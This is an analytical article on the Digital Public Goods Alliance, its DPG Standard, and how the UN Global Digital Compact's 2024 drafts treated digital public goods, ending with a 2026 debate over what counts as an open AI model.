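# The Digital Public Goods Alliance and the UN Global Digital Compact of 2024

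## The Alliance, digital public goods and the Compact

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024. It covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and artificial intelligence, and is not legally binding. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (the Alliance) is a body of governments, UN agencies and other organisations that promotes digital public goods. These are, roughly, open software, data, AI systems and content that serve development and meet certain tests of privacy and safety. The Alliance campaigned for the Compact to include the term "digital public goods".

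Both the Alliance and the Compact go back to the same UN panel. In July 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which had 20 members, was led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, and reported in June 2019. In recommendation 1B, the panel proposed that a broad alliance, including the UN, create a platform for sharing digital public goods, engaging talent and pooling data sets. The platform was to respect privacy and serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. Guterres reproduced the recommendation a year later in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020).

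### The Alliance

The Alliance launched in December 2019 in response to recommendation 1B, according to its *DPGA Strategy 2021 2026*. Its founders were the governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF, and iSPIRT, an Indian software-industry think tank. All four had been "champions" of the recommendation, meaning they led the discussion group that followed it up for the UN.

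The Alliance is not a legal entity. It describes itself, in a text reproduced by Policy Commons, as an initiative that its host organisations support jointly. UNICEF and Norad, the Norwegian government's aid agency, host the Secretariat, which does the daily work under a chief executive. The founders first governed the Alliance through an interim strategy group. A board with a wider membership took over in January 2022, according to *DPGA Welcomes Governance Board* (2022). The board no longer includes iSPIRT. Its six members, according to the Alliance's *DPGA Governance Board* page, are now Norad, UNICEF, Sierra Leone, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), Germany's development ministry and the EkStep Foundation.

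The Alliance has very few funders. Norad, the only core funder, is providing 96 million Norwegian kroner for 2024 to 2028. The Gates Foundation is giving 2.7 million US dollars for 2023 to 2027, earmarked for 50-in-5, a campaign to help 50 countries build shared digital systems. The Secretariat presents itself as neutral and independent, and all its funders accept a code of conduct meant to keep it that way, but Norad also hosts the Secretariat and sits on the board that oversees it. Two UN agencies help govern the Alliance, so it was not an outsider when it lobbied the UN over the Compact.

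Each member commits to particular activities, which the Alliance publishes in a list called its Roadmap (unrelated to the Secretary-General's report of that name). Kenya, which joined in November 2026, is a fairly typical case. According to the Alliance's home page, *Unlocking the potential of open-source to drive real-world impact*, Kenya promised to run its national open-source office as a hub for other African governments, expand a training programme from 70 civil servants to more than 200, and nominate at least two Kenyan products for recognition as digital public goods.

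The Secretariat runs that recognition process. It maintains the test that products must pass (the DPG Standard), reviews applications and keeps the public list of successful products (the DPG Registry). It also argues for digital public goods in forums such as the Compact negotiations.

### What a digital public good is

The term "digital public goods" was in use by 2017, but the definition now in general use comes from a footnote in Guterres's 2020 Roadmap. He wrote that digital public goods "can be defined as" open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content, provided that they adhere to privacy and other applicable laws, standards and best practices and do no harm. At the end of the report, he urged governments, companies and the UN system to promote all five, and he welcomed the formation of the Digital Public Goods Alliance.

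Elsewhere in the same report, Guterres used the term more loosely, applying it also to real-time predictions from big data, such as those that might reveal a new disease outbreak. His underlying complaint was that the internet had started as a public, open-source network but had steadily become less so, with copyright and proprietary systems keeping useful tools from the poorer countries that most needed them. He conceded that openness alone would not fix this, because somebody still has to pay to adapt an open product and deploy it on a large scale.

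The Alliance repeats the footnote almost word for word on its page *About Digital Public Goods*, but in practice it uses a slightly different definition. It recognises four categories: software, data, AI systems and content collections. Open standards are no longer a separate category, and "AI models" have become "AI systems", a change with consequences discussed in a later section. The Alliance has also added the condition that a digital public good must help attain the SDGs. In its reflections on the India AI Impact Summit, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) attributes this condition to the Secretary-General's definition. The footnote does not contain it, although the surrounding paragraph links digital public goods to the goals. The condition makes purpose part of the test, so a program can be open, lawful and harmless and still fail because it has nothing to do with development.

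DHIS2 is a free software platform, developed at the University of Oslo, that health ministries use to collect and analyse data from clinics. Guterres pointed to its COVID-19 package in the United Nations Roadmap, and the Alliance counts DHIS2 among its verified digital public goods.

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). Street lighting is the usual example. Code such as DHIS2 is non-rival because a copy for one ministry takes nothing from another. Whether code is excludable depends on the law. A software company can use copyright to shut out anyone who does not pay, and an open licence gives up that power. Almost any open-source program therefore comes close to being a public good in the economist's sense, even if it is useless or dangerous. The Alliance's definition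 is narrower because it adds conditions about law, harm and purpose that the economic definition lacks.

The term "digital public goods" has some basis in economics. Economists expect markets to supply too few public goods, because the maker cannot charge everyone who benefits. The Alliance makes much the same argument when it calls for public investment in open datasets to overcome market failures.

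The Alliance looks for more than open source code. DHIS2 is open source because its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. To become a digital public good, it also had to meet the Alliance's requirements on privacy, documentation, ownership and several other points. The Alliance describes this as moving "beyond the 'open source' label".

People most often confuse digital public goods with digital public infrastructure, perhaps because UN texts often mention them together. A digital public good is a product that anyone may take and adapt. Digital public infrastructure consists of shared systems already in operation, such as identity, payments and data exchange, with servers, staff and budgets, on which people and many other services depend. A government can build this infrastructure from digital public goods or buy it from a proprietary vendor. A country with almost no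 digital public infrastructure can still use a digital public good such as DHIS2. Under its commitments to the Alliance, Kenya plans to build digital public goods into its identity, payment and data-exchange systems, running on a national data centre.

### The DPG Standard

The Alliance turned its definition into a test of nine indicators. An earlier version, which it used for a preliminary review of early-grade reading projects, had 51. The Alliance's *Submission Guide* sets out what an applicant must show:

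1. **Relevance to the SDGs:** a description linking the product to particular targets under the goals.
2. **Open licence:** a public link to a licence on the Alliance's approved list.
3. **Clear ownership:** documents showing who owns the product.
4. **Platform independence:** if the product relies on closed components, evidence that open ones could replace them without a major overhaul.
5. **Documentation:** enough on the code, data or content for others to use it.
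6. **Data extraction:** a way to move non-personal data in and out in non-proprietary formats.
7. **Privacy and applicable laws:** privacy policies and terms of service, where the product collects personal data.
8. **Standards and best practices:** a list of those that the product follows.
9. **Do no harm by design:** steps to protect personal data, to deal with illegal or inappropriate content and to guard users against harassment, as far as each applies.

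Only an authorised representative of the owner may apply. The Secretariat's technical team checks the application against every indicator and tries to finish within 30 days. Products that pass go on the Registry for one year, after which the owner must renew the listing. If a product no longer meets the Standard, or its owner does not reply, the team marks the product as expired and removes it.

The Standard is open, and anyone may propose changes, which a Standard Council reviews. The biggest recent change to the general rules concerned privacy. The Secretariat and the Open Knowledge Foundation assembled a group of privacy experts in April 2024, and in September 2025 the Alliance introduced six requirements based on their work. Applicants must now say, for instance, whether their product collects only the personal data it needs to function, and how it deletes that data.

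This is mostly a review of documents. The Alliance states in its *Digital Public Goods Standard* that reviewers judge the design of the core product and do not evaluate local implementations. If a ministry set up DHIS2 carelessly and exposed patients' records, DHIS2 would remain a digital public good. This limit seems hard to avoid, since a small secretariat could not inspect every installation. But it means that, in practice, "do no harm" in the definition requires only that a product be designed with precautions against harm.

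### The Compact

While the Alliance was building its Standard, the UN was working towards a wider agreement. Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the future of international cooperation. The Compact would set out "shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". He meant it to build on the 2020 Roadmap, which had defined digital public goods and praised the Alliance.

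Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* describes the consultations and negotiations that followed. In October 2022 the UN ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden became co-facilitators, responsible for running the consultations and guiding the text. They held eight thematic sessions between March and June 2023. One, on the "global digital commons", covered both digital public goods and digital public infrastructure, so the subject was on the agenda well before the first draft. Zambia replaced Rwanda in October 2023. Sweden and Zambia published the first full draft, known as the zero draft, on 1 April 2024 and then led the negotiations.

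The adopted Compact has five objectives:

- to close digital divides and speed up progress on the SDGs;
- to widen inclusion in the digital economy and its benefits;
- to foster an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights;
- to advance responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance;
- to improve the international governance of AI.

Digital public goods come under the first.

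States struggled to agree on the Compact. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from a think tank of developing countries, describes a basic split over who should govern digital technology. Developed countries wanted companies, engineers and civil society to share the role with governments, while developing countries wanted governments to decide, with the UN at the centre. Late in the negotiations, the text went through a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*.

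The Compact was an annex to the Pact for the Future, so its adoption depended on the Pact's. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed amending the Pact to oppose UN intervention in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to a UN press release. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, and the Compact with it, without a vote.

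No state ever voted on the Compact itself, so those 143 votes were not votes in support of it. Adoption by consensus means only that nobody forced a vote, and a government can still disown the result. TASS reported that Russia did so, announcing that it was distancing itself from the consensus on both documents.

### What "we commit" means

In the Compact, "we commit" expresses a political promise. No parliament has to ratify the text, no court can enforce it, and a government that does nothing about a commitment breaks no treaty. According to the South Centre's brief, the Pact, and by extension the Compact, "at best reflects the aspirations of Member States". A government that ignores the Compact risks only some embarrassment at the high-level review planned for 2027.

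The Compact's instructions to the UN's own staff have had more effect than its promises about digital public goods. The General Assembly can direct those staff, but it cannot order a government to buy open software. The Compact provided for an office to coordinate digital work across the UN, and after a further Assembly resolution in December 2024, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened on 1 January 2025. The promises about digital public goods mostly lack a mechanism of this kind because they depend on what each government chooses to fund and use.

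A non-binding text can also gain weight when diplomats copy its phrases into later resolutions, because the phrases become hard to remove. But the South Centre reports that within months of the Compact's adoption some states were uncomfortable about reusing its language, most visibly in negotiations over a resolution on information technology for sustainable development. This is the account of one observer, Aishwarya Narayanan, but one who worked with the New York office of a UN-linked trade agency during the summit.

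States adopted the Compact, and international and regional organisations, companies, universities, the technical community and civil society groups may endorse it. The Compact had 315 endorsements by the end of 2024, but the United Nations list of endorsers includes individuals as well as institutions. The UN's target, published in *Follow-up and review action 3*, was 1,000 by the end of 2025.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that works for an open internet, told its members in its *Global Digital Compact News Update* that endorsing the Compact means accepting its vision and principles. The society then decided not to endorse it. Its *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Endorsement Decision* explains that the society found the vision and principles close to its own mission but wanted to see how the UN would carry out the Compact.

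## What the Alliance asked for and how the wording changed

On 23 February 2024 the co-facilitators, Sweden and Zambia, circulated an outline of the Compact, known as the "structural elements", that did not mention digital public goods. It was the last step before the zero draft. Governments discussed the outline on 29 February and had until 8 March to send written comments, according to Digital Watch's unofficial, machine-generated summary of the meeting.

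### The appeal of March 2024

The Secretariat objected publicly on 5 March, three days before the deadline, in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Co-shaping our Digital Future* (2024). It complained that the outline also lacked any broader reference to open source, open innovation or open access. It warned that a Compact without a prominent reference to digital public goods "will set digital cooperation back instead of advancing ...".

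The Alliance asked its supporters to fill in a UN feedback form, which would take less than five minutes, and at the very least to write that digital public goods should be an area of commitment. The Secretariat also proposed that the last commitment on the form read "promote digital public goods and digital public infrastructure for inclusive development".

The Secretariat argued that governments and donors needed to "significantly increase and strategically prioritise and reallocate funding" for developing and maintaining digital public goods, and that developing countries would also need training, technical assistance and help with implementation. It hoped that a prominent reference in the Compact would help secure this funding and support.

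The Secretariat said that Colombia, Estonia, Mexico, Norway and Singapore had "independently emphasised the significance of DPGs" during the consultations. It added that the Small States Group and the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, had taken the same position. "Independently" overstates Norway's distance from the Alliance, since Norway co-founded it and is its only core funder. Estonia was not fully independent either, since the same appeal quotes its digital ambassador among the Alliance's members. Colombia, Mexico, Singapore and the two groups are better evidence of support from outside the Alliance.

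The Alliance seems to have been less visible in the written consultation a year earlier. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists well over a hundred papers from 2022 and 2023, none under the Alliance's name. UNICEF and UNDP, both members of its board, each sent one in April 2023, as did Singapore and the Group of 77. The list covers only papers, but the Secretariat may well have spoken at meetings or worked through its members. The March appeal is the clearest record of what the Alliance wanted.

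### From the zero draft to the adopted text

The co-facilitators published the next version, the zero draft, on 1 April, with a group of paragraphs headed "Digital public goods and infrastructure". Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, welcomed the focus of those paragraphs in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024).

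The co-facilitators then revised the text four times (Rev.1 to Rev.4) and made a small final correction in September. The table tracks changes to the passages on digital public goods.

| Version (2024) | Description of digital public goods | Related commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Open-source software, platforms, data, standards and content, free to use and adapt | Recognition of the "digital public goods standard"; more money for digital public infrastructure only |
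| Rev.1, 15 May | AI models added | Recognition of the standard removed; more money for digital public goods as well |
| Rev.2, 26 June | New claim that they "can facilitate digital cooperation and investment" | Data and AI systems added to what states will develop |
| Rev.3, 11 July | "Open data" in place of "data"; still free to use and adapt | Same list and same funding promise |
| Rev.4, 27 August | Apparently the final wording: open software, data, AI models, standards and content that respect privacy and other applicable law and do no harm | Apparently the final wording |
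| 6 September version | No reported change | No reported change |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Final wording, as under Rev.4 | States will develop open-source software, open data, open AI models and open standards; funding promise kept |

#### The standard that disappeared

Paragraph 15(c) of the zero draft would have committed states to recognise, by 2030, "the digital public goods standard" as an enabler of investment and digital cooperation. The Alliance had not publicly requested this in its March appeal. The draft did not name the Alliance, but the phrase almost certainly refers to its DPG Standard. Every UN member would in effect have endorsed that standard, and a ministry or development bank could have cited the Compact as a reason to fund products on the DPG Registry.

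The co-facilitators dropped the clause after six weeks, leaving it out of the United Nations' *GDC rev.1*, dated 15 May, and never restored it. In Rev.2 they added similar words to paragraph 14, but applied them to digital public goods themselves, which "can facilitate digital cooperation and investment". Under this wording, states would praise digital public goods without endorsing anyone's method of identifying them.

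No public record appears to show who asked for the deletion. Governments sent their comments on the February outline through e-delegate, the UN's portal for delegations, and if they did the same with the zero draft, a request to delete the clause may have left no public trace. One possible reason is that some states disliked endorsing a test controlled by a body outside the UN system, which would fit the position of the developing countries that wanted governments to set the rules. But this is a guess, and the Group of 77, to which most of those countries belong, was on the Alliance's own list of supporters. The co-facilitators may also have had a more mundane reason for the deletion.

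#### The money

The Alliance did better on funding. In the zero draft, states promised to "increase and strategically reallocate investment and funding", but only for digital public infrastructure. A government could have kept that promise without spending anything on open products. In Rev.1 the co-facilitators extended the promise to digital public goods. They also removed the commitment to reallocate funding and kept only the commitment to increase it.

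Rev.1 contained a second gain of this kind. The zero draft had encouraged partnerships that would use "technology" to advance the SDGs, and the revised clause referred specifically to digital public goods and infrastructure. Neither change attracted much public comment, but both remained in the adopted text.

#### The broken silence and the last rewording

The drafts up to and including Rev.3 described digital public goods as things people could freely use and adapt, with no condition about privacy, legality or harm. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) still contained this description when the co-facilitators put it under a silence procedure. It is dated 11 July, but ICANN (2024), which coordinates the internet's domain names, says it was published on 12 July.

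A blog post, *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), lists the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those whose objections by the 16 July deadline broke the silence procedure. These governments wanted different things from the Compact, so their complaints probably differed.

No published account gives digital public goods as a reason for the objections. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by a research foundation that studies the internet's naming system, lists internet governance, shutdowns and freedom of expression among the contested subjects, but the list is incomplete because it omits AI and data governance. DNSRF also explains that under this procedure states reopen only the passages on which somebody has broken silence. If the co-facilitators kept to that rule, some government must have reopened paragraph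 14, because its wording changed soon afterwards. No published account identifies that government.

By then the talks were closed to outside organisations, which had last commented in a formal consultation in May. They had one more chance on 22 August, when, according to DNSRF, a series of speakers read out two-minute statements. Rev.4 is dated 27 August.

The UN's list of drafts stops at Rev.3, so outsiders learned about the last two versions mainly through leaks and mailing lists. Alexander (2024), of American University, sent Rev.4 to an ICANN list on 28 August. On first reading, she noted "more caution" about digital public infrastructure and did not mention digital public goods. Another list member reported that states had until 15:00 the next day to object under a second silence procedure. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation counted more than ten objecting states but did not distinguish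 between the two silence procedures.

The second round also led to small changes. In an exchange that began with Alexander (2024), *Latest on GDC*, another subscriber described two differences between Rev.4 and the 6 September version: weaker language on internet shutdowns in paragraph 29(d) and one substituted word in paragraph 31(f). Justin Fair, a US State Department official, confirmed that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs. He added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were arguing about the Pact for the Future instead.

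Paragraph 14 still had the old description on 11 July, and the September correction did not change it. The final wording must therefore have first appeared in Rev.4, unless somebody changed the paragraph in the two weeks before adoption, which Fair's account makes unlikely.

### What the adopted text commits states to

Paragraph 14 defines digital public goods and describes their benefits, but states only "recognize" these points and do not commit to any action. The definition covers the same five kinds of open product as Guterres's 2020 Roadmap, under nearly the same conditions about law and harm. The stated benefits are that digital public goods help societies to direct technology to their own development needs and can encourage cooperation and investment.

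The co-facilitators returned to the Roadmap's wording, which added a safety test but removed the drafts' only explanation of openness. Under the earlier wording, a program that people could not freely adapt was clearly not a digital public good. The adopted Compact puts the word "open" in front of each item without defining it. The lack of a definition matters much more for AI models than for software, because "open source" has a settled meaning for software but not for models.

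The paragraph omits three parts of the Alliance's own system. It does not require a digital public good to serve the SDGs, it has no equivalent of the nine indicators, and it does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a product does harm. A government could therefore call its new health app a digital public good in the Compact's sense without submitting it to the Alliance or any other reviewer.

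In paragraph 16, states describe digital public goods and digital public infrastructure as key drivers of inclusive digital transformation. They acknowledge there that both need more investment, without giving a figure or specifying who should pay.

The commitments are in paragraph 17, with a deadline of 2030. Under 17(a), states commit to develop, disseminate and maintain safe and secure open-source software, open data, open AI models and open standards that benefit society as a whole. This is the Compact's strongest sentence on open source. The word "maintain" matters because an open program that nobody updates soon becomes unsafe to run. But the clause leaves out open content and sets no quantity. It does not oblige governments to prefer open software when they buy, or to publish code they have already paid for. It also does not use the term "digital public goods", so the conditions in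 paragraph 14 do not clearly apply to it, and it relies on the words "safe and secure" instead.

Under paragraph 17(b), states will promote open standards and interoperability so that people can use digital public goods on different platforms and systems. This could let a health ministry move records from an open system such as DHIS2 into a national database without paying for a special connector. The Compact does not specify which standards count as open, or whether a company may charge others for using one.

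In 17(e), states promise to increase investment and funding for the development of digital public goods and digital public infrastructure, especially in developing countries. The Compact gives no baseline or amount, so it would be hard to show that any government had broken this promise. It also does not say how to divide the money between the two, so a donor that paid only for a proprietary identity system could reasonably claim to be carrying out 17(e). The clause refers only to development, whereas the Alliance had also asked for money for maintenance.

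Paragraph 17(f) requires the least. States will encourage partnerships that use digital public goods and infrastructure to support the SDGs, involving governments, companies, civil society, technical and academic communities and international organisations. Most of what the Alliance already does would count.

The Compact is more specific about internet access. States commit to connecting the 2.6 billion people who are still offline, and anyone can check their progress. Paragraph 17 has no comparable number, such as a count of products in use or a share of public spending on software.

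Open data appears again under the fourth objective, on data governance. In paragraph 41, states undertake to enable open data initiatives that stakeholders of all kinds, including communities and individuals, develop and manage. A government can therefore support other people's projects while keeping its own data closed. Paragraph 45(c), which is narrower and more practical, calls for open and accessible data systems for disaster early warning, early action and crisis response. A weather service could meet this, for example, by sharing its rainfall readings with neighbouring countries. Neither paragraph mentions open licences or digital public goods, and neither creates a general duty to publish official data.

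### How much credit the Alliance can take

Digital public goods were missing from the outline of 23 February, the Secretariat complained on 5 March, and they had their own heading on 1 April. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Alliance's campaign worked.

However, the term would probably have returned without the appeal, because it already had many supporters, some of whom had spoken up well before then. At the June 2023 session on the global digital commons, Singapore's First Secretary, Matthew Wong (2023), urged states to invest together in those commons. The same month, Global Partners Digital (2023) noted that a proposal for a common blueprint for digital transformation referred to digital public goods without defining them. That September, the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC AN Proactive Advice UN Global Digital Compact Process* (2023) listed them among the Compact's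 topics. According to the Secretariat, the Group of 77 had also backed digital public goods before the Secretariat published its appeal, and co-facilitators who need consensus cannot easily ignore a bloc of that size.

Not all of this support was for the same idea. According to the summary of the February meeting, Colombia raised digital public goods while discussing data governance, and wanted rules that would protect them and prevent monopolies. This is quite different from campaigning for open-source products that have passed a test. The Alliance may have helped turn loosely defined support into a separate heading with commitments under it, but this is hard to establish because the co-facilitators have not published their reasons.

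Matching words are better evidence than timing, but the evidence here is mixed. The exact phrase that the Secretariat proposed does not appear in the zero draft or any later version. However, the Secretariat wrote on 5 March of the need to "strategically prioritise and reallocate funding", and less than four weeks later the zero draft included a promise to "strategically reallocate investment and funding". The wording is unusual enough to suggest copying or a common source. But the drafters applied it only to infrastructure, not to the products that the Secretariat wanted to fund.

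The clause on the standard is the most likely sign of the Alliance's influence. Few people outside its circle had reason to want the UN to recognise the DPG Standard, so the proposal probably came from the Secretariat or from a friendly government or agency, though no public submission proves this. If this is right, the Alliance got recognition of its standard into a UN draft but could not keep it there.

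The final definition is harder to attribute. It suited the Alliance very well, but any delegation that wanted a safer text could have taken the same words from the 2020 Roadmap. The Secretariat had no seat in the closed talks of July and August, but Norway did and had good reason to speak for the Alliance. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, welcomed digital public goods as one of the Compact's key elements in his statement to the September summit, *GA: Summit of the Future*, and said that Norway helps to finance them. He did not say whether Norway had asked for the new wording.

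## What counts as an open AI model

In paragraph 60 of the Compact, as in paragraphs 14 and 17(a), states promote open AI models without defining "open". Paragraph 60 adds open training data and compute (the computing power for training and running models). Because it lists the data separately, a government could argue that a model with secret training data still counts as open. Another could reply that the drafters meant open models and open training data to go together, and the text does not settle the question.

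An AI model has more parts than an ordinary program. Developers write code that processes a large body of data, and this training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Someone with only the weights can run the model and adapt it with further training, but cannot inspect the training data, check it for bias, or rebuild the model from scratch. Many developers publish the weights but not the data, which people in the field call releasing "open weights".

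### What the Alliance requires

The Alliance has accepted applications for AI systems under revised rules since May 2025. The Secretariat's chief technology officer, Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, lists three components that a developer must publish:

- **Data:** every dataset used to train, validate and test the system, under a licence that meets the Open Definition, a common standard for open data and content.
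- **Code:** the programs for preparing data, training, testing and running the system, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.
- **Model:** the architecture under an OSI-approved licence, and the weights on terms that conform to OSI's software definition.

The developer must also supply a model card and a datasheet. The model card covers the system's intended uses, unsuitable uses, measured performance and known weaknesses. The datasheet covers where the data came from and how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled it. The developer also answers questions about risk, including effects on vulnerable groups, tests for bias, possible misuse and any guardrails. The Alliance encourages a fuller risk assessment but does not require one.

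These rules apply to AI systems, whereas the Compact refers to models. A ministry that published a model's weights could plausibly claim to be carrying out paragraph 17(a), but the Alliance would reject them because they are only one component of a system.

The rules took about two years to settle. In 2023 the Secretariat and UNICEF convened an expert group of more than 50 people, including staff from Google, UNESCO, Creative Commons and OSI. According to Gimpel in *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, the group considered grading AI systems by how open they were. It dropped the idea largely because the DPG Standard is itself pass-or-fail. In August 2024 it recommended using OSI's forthcoming definition of open-source AI as the test.

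OSI released that definition on 28 October 2024. It requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and code but can withhold training data if it describes the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, the definition sorts data into open, public, obtainable and unshareable types, so OSI expected some data to stay private.

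The Alliance declined to follow OSI on this point. One day after the release, its chief executive announced that the Standard Council would propose to keep open training data mandatory. Nordhaug (2024), in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, argued that a looser rule for AI could undermine the open data movement, since the Alliance had just tightened its licence rules for datasets. She also wanted to hear more from developing countries first, and left open the possibility of loosening the requirement later.

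| | OSI's definition | Expert group's advice | DPG Standard since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Open | Open | Open |
| Training data | A detailed description is enough | As OSI, plus as much data as possible through open subsets, samples, synthetic data or controlled access | All open |
| Licences that forbid harmful uses | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Risk | No separate test | Mandatory risk assessment, responsible-use guide, safety plan and carbon estimate | Minimum information required; fuller assessment optional |

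The Council was therefore stricter than its expert advisers on data and more lenient on risk. It may have been lenient on risk to help small teams, whose limited resources had worried the expert group. But a small team may find it much harder to clear the rights to an entire training set than to write a risk assessment.

### The dispute of June 2026

The Asian Development Bank, a member of the Alliance since 2024, commissioned a study of whether these rules suit AI. UN University's institute in Macau carried it out with the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the report of that study, draws on a literature review, interviews with 20 specialists and a survey of 37.

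Stinckwich and colleagues start from the claim that openness comes in degrees. A developer can open some components but not others, or open them in stages. Many systems built for public benefit depend on data that nobody can publish without breaching privacy, the law or the rights of a community, so an all-or-nothing rule shuts them out. They see the near-absence of recognised AI systems as a sign that the rule does not fit the conditions in which people build these systems.

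They make two recommendations on openness. The first is to adopt the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme that sorts models into three classes by how many of about 16 components are available under open licences. The classes, from least to most open, are Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. Gimpel places OSI's definition roughly level with Open Tooling. The second recommendation is a formal route for systems that rely on sensitive data. A data trust or similar institution would control access to the data and would have to specify the legal basis, who may use the data, how the benefits are shared and who is responsible for misuse.

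The Secretariat replied on 23 June, before the official launch on 25 June (UN ODET, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report*, 2026). In the reply, *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) agree that there is no global consensus on what openness in AI means. They already use the Model Openness Framework to describe components, but they treat its top class, Open Science, as a pass-or-fail minimum for an AI system to be a digital public good.

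They argue that three of the Alliance's other requirements lose their meaning without the training data: relevance to the SDGs, platform independence and doing no harm. The argument is strongest for platform independence, because a health ministry that cannot retrain a model depends on the original developer for every major new version. It is weaker for the SDGs, because anyone can see that a tuberculosis detector serves a health goal without seeing the X-rays it was trained on. For harm, the argument is mixed, because open data lets outsiders look for bias but may expose the people it describes.

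Gimpel and Mirón Torres concede that fewer AI systems qualify under the rule and that "some genuinely useful systems trained on sensitive data" cannot pass at present. They would rather develop better ways of governing shared data before relaxing the rule. The Secretariat was already reviewing the open-data clause a year after its last update. Both sides want institutions that can look after sensitive data, and they disagree mainly about whether to admit systems that use such data before those institutions have been shown to work.

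The evidence for the graded approach is fairly thin. In the survey, respondents who rated "open-source" highly tended to rate public benefit lower, which Stinckwich and colleagues interpret as a tension between maximum openness and safe outcomes. But the survey measured the priorities of only 37 people and did not test whether open systems do more harm. Not all the interviewees favoured flexibility. One insisted that users must never have to consult a rights holder, which is hard to reconcile with controlled access to data.

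In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among 243 products, although the rector of UN University wrote in the report's foreword that none had gained recognition. Such a low number might mean that the rule is too strict, that few developers have applied, or that most AI systems marketed as open are not very open.

The graded approach also has a practical problem, because the Registry must either list a product or leave it out, and Stinckwich and colleagues do not propose a lowest class that should qualify. Their data route partly addresses this by setting conditions for one kind of exception. Without a minimum, though, a developer could advertise a grade of openness as if it were an endorsement.

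The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *From individual projects to stronger communities* (July 2026) offers guidance for open projects whose content AI companies collect on a large scale without giving anything back. This collection raises costs for projects that often rely on volunteers. A community that opens a dataset in its own language so that a local model can meet the Alliance's requirements risks the same treatment. Some newer data licences require users to share benefits with the community, but few of them would qualify under a rule that allows only fully open terms.

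### Three cases

The practical difference between the approaches is easiest to see with invented but realistic examples.

If a company publishes the weights of a large language model but says almost nothing about the training data, a government could probably call the model open under the Compact, since people can use and adapt it. The model would fail the DPG Standard on data and might also fail on its licence, because some companies write their own terms, with naming conditions or a requirement that very large platforms obtain separate permission. In the graded approach, the model could belong to the lowest class, but only if its licence were open and it came with the right documentation.

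The Digital Public Goods Alliance objects to the label as well as the practice. Its *open data for public interest ai* says that people often misuse the term "open-source AI" for systems of this kind. This matters for the Compact because a government that bought hosting for such a model could report the purchase as progress under paragraph 17(a).

Suppose a university trains a small language model to answer farmers' questions in Khmer, and publishes the weights, code, training texts and documentation. The model would be open on any reading of the Compact and would reach the top class of the Model Openness Framework. It could also pass the Standard if it met the general indicators. Gimpel and Mirón Torres favour small, local models for specific tasks, partly because they are cheaper to run and easier to audit.

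Even here, an open model may not be useful. Openly licensed text is scarce in many languages, so the university may have too little to train a good model. Farmers or their advisers also need computers to run it on, which an open licence does not pay for. In the survey, respondents from countries less prepared for AI gave more weight to a system being free of charge.

A health ministry might train a model to detect tuberculosis from patients' confidential X-rays and publish everything except the X-rays. The Compact seems to allow this, and its privacy condition is a good reason to withhold the images, but the Standard does not allow it. Publishing the X-rays would not solve the problem, because the ministry would then fail the Standard's privacy indicator. To meet the Standard, it would have to start again with data it could lawfully publish, perhaps synthetic images, and might end up with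 a worse model.

The model could qualify as open under OSI's definition if the ministry described the data well enough. It could also have qualified under the expert group's advice, with a sample of the data or controlled access to it. Under the graded approach, a hospital trust could let approved researchers examine the X-rays while everyone else used the model.

The strongest case against the Alliance's rule is that poorer countries particularly need models trained on their own patients' records, and the rule makes such models very hard to recognise as digital public goods. According to research cited by Stinckwich and colleagues, most clinical datasets for AI come from a few rich settings, mainly the United States and China. Tools trained on them work less well where diseases and patients differ. An exception for health data with independent oversight seems reasonable, provided that the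 Alliance checks the oversight and does not simply accept a developer's claim that the data is too sensitive to share.

### Whether an open model can be safe

Under paragraph 17(a), open models are supposed to be "safe and secure", and under paragraph 14 digital public goods must do no harm. These standards are demanding for a model that nobody can recall. If a dangerous flaw turns up in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can change it or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, their copies go on working. The Alliance can remove the model from the Registry, but this only withdraws its recommendation.

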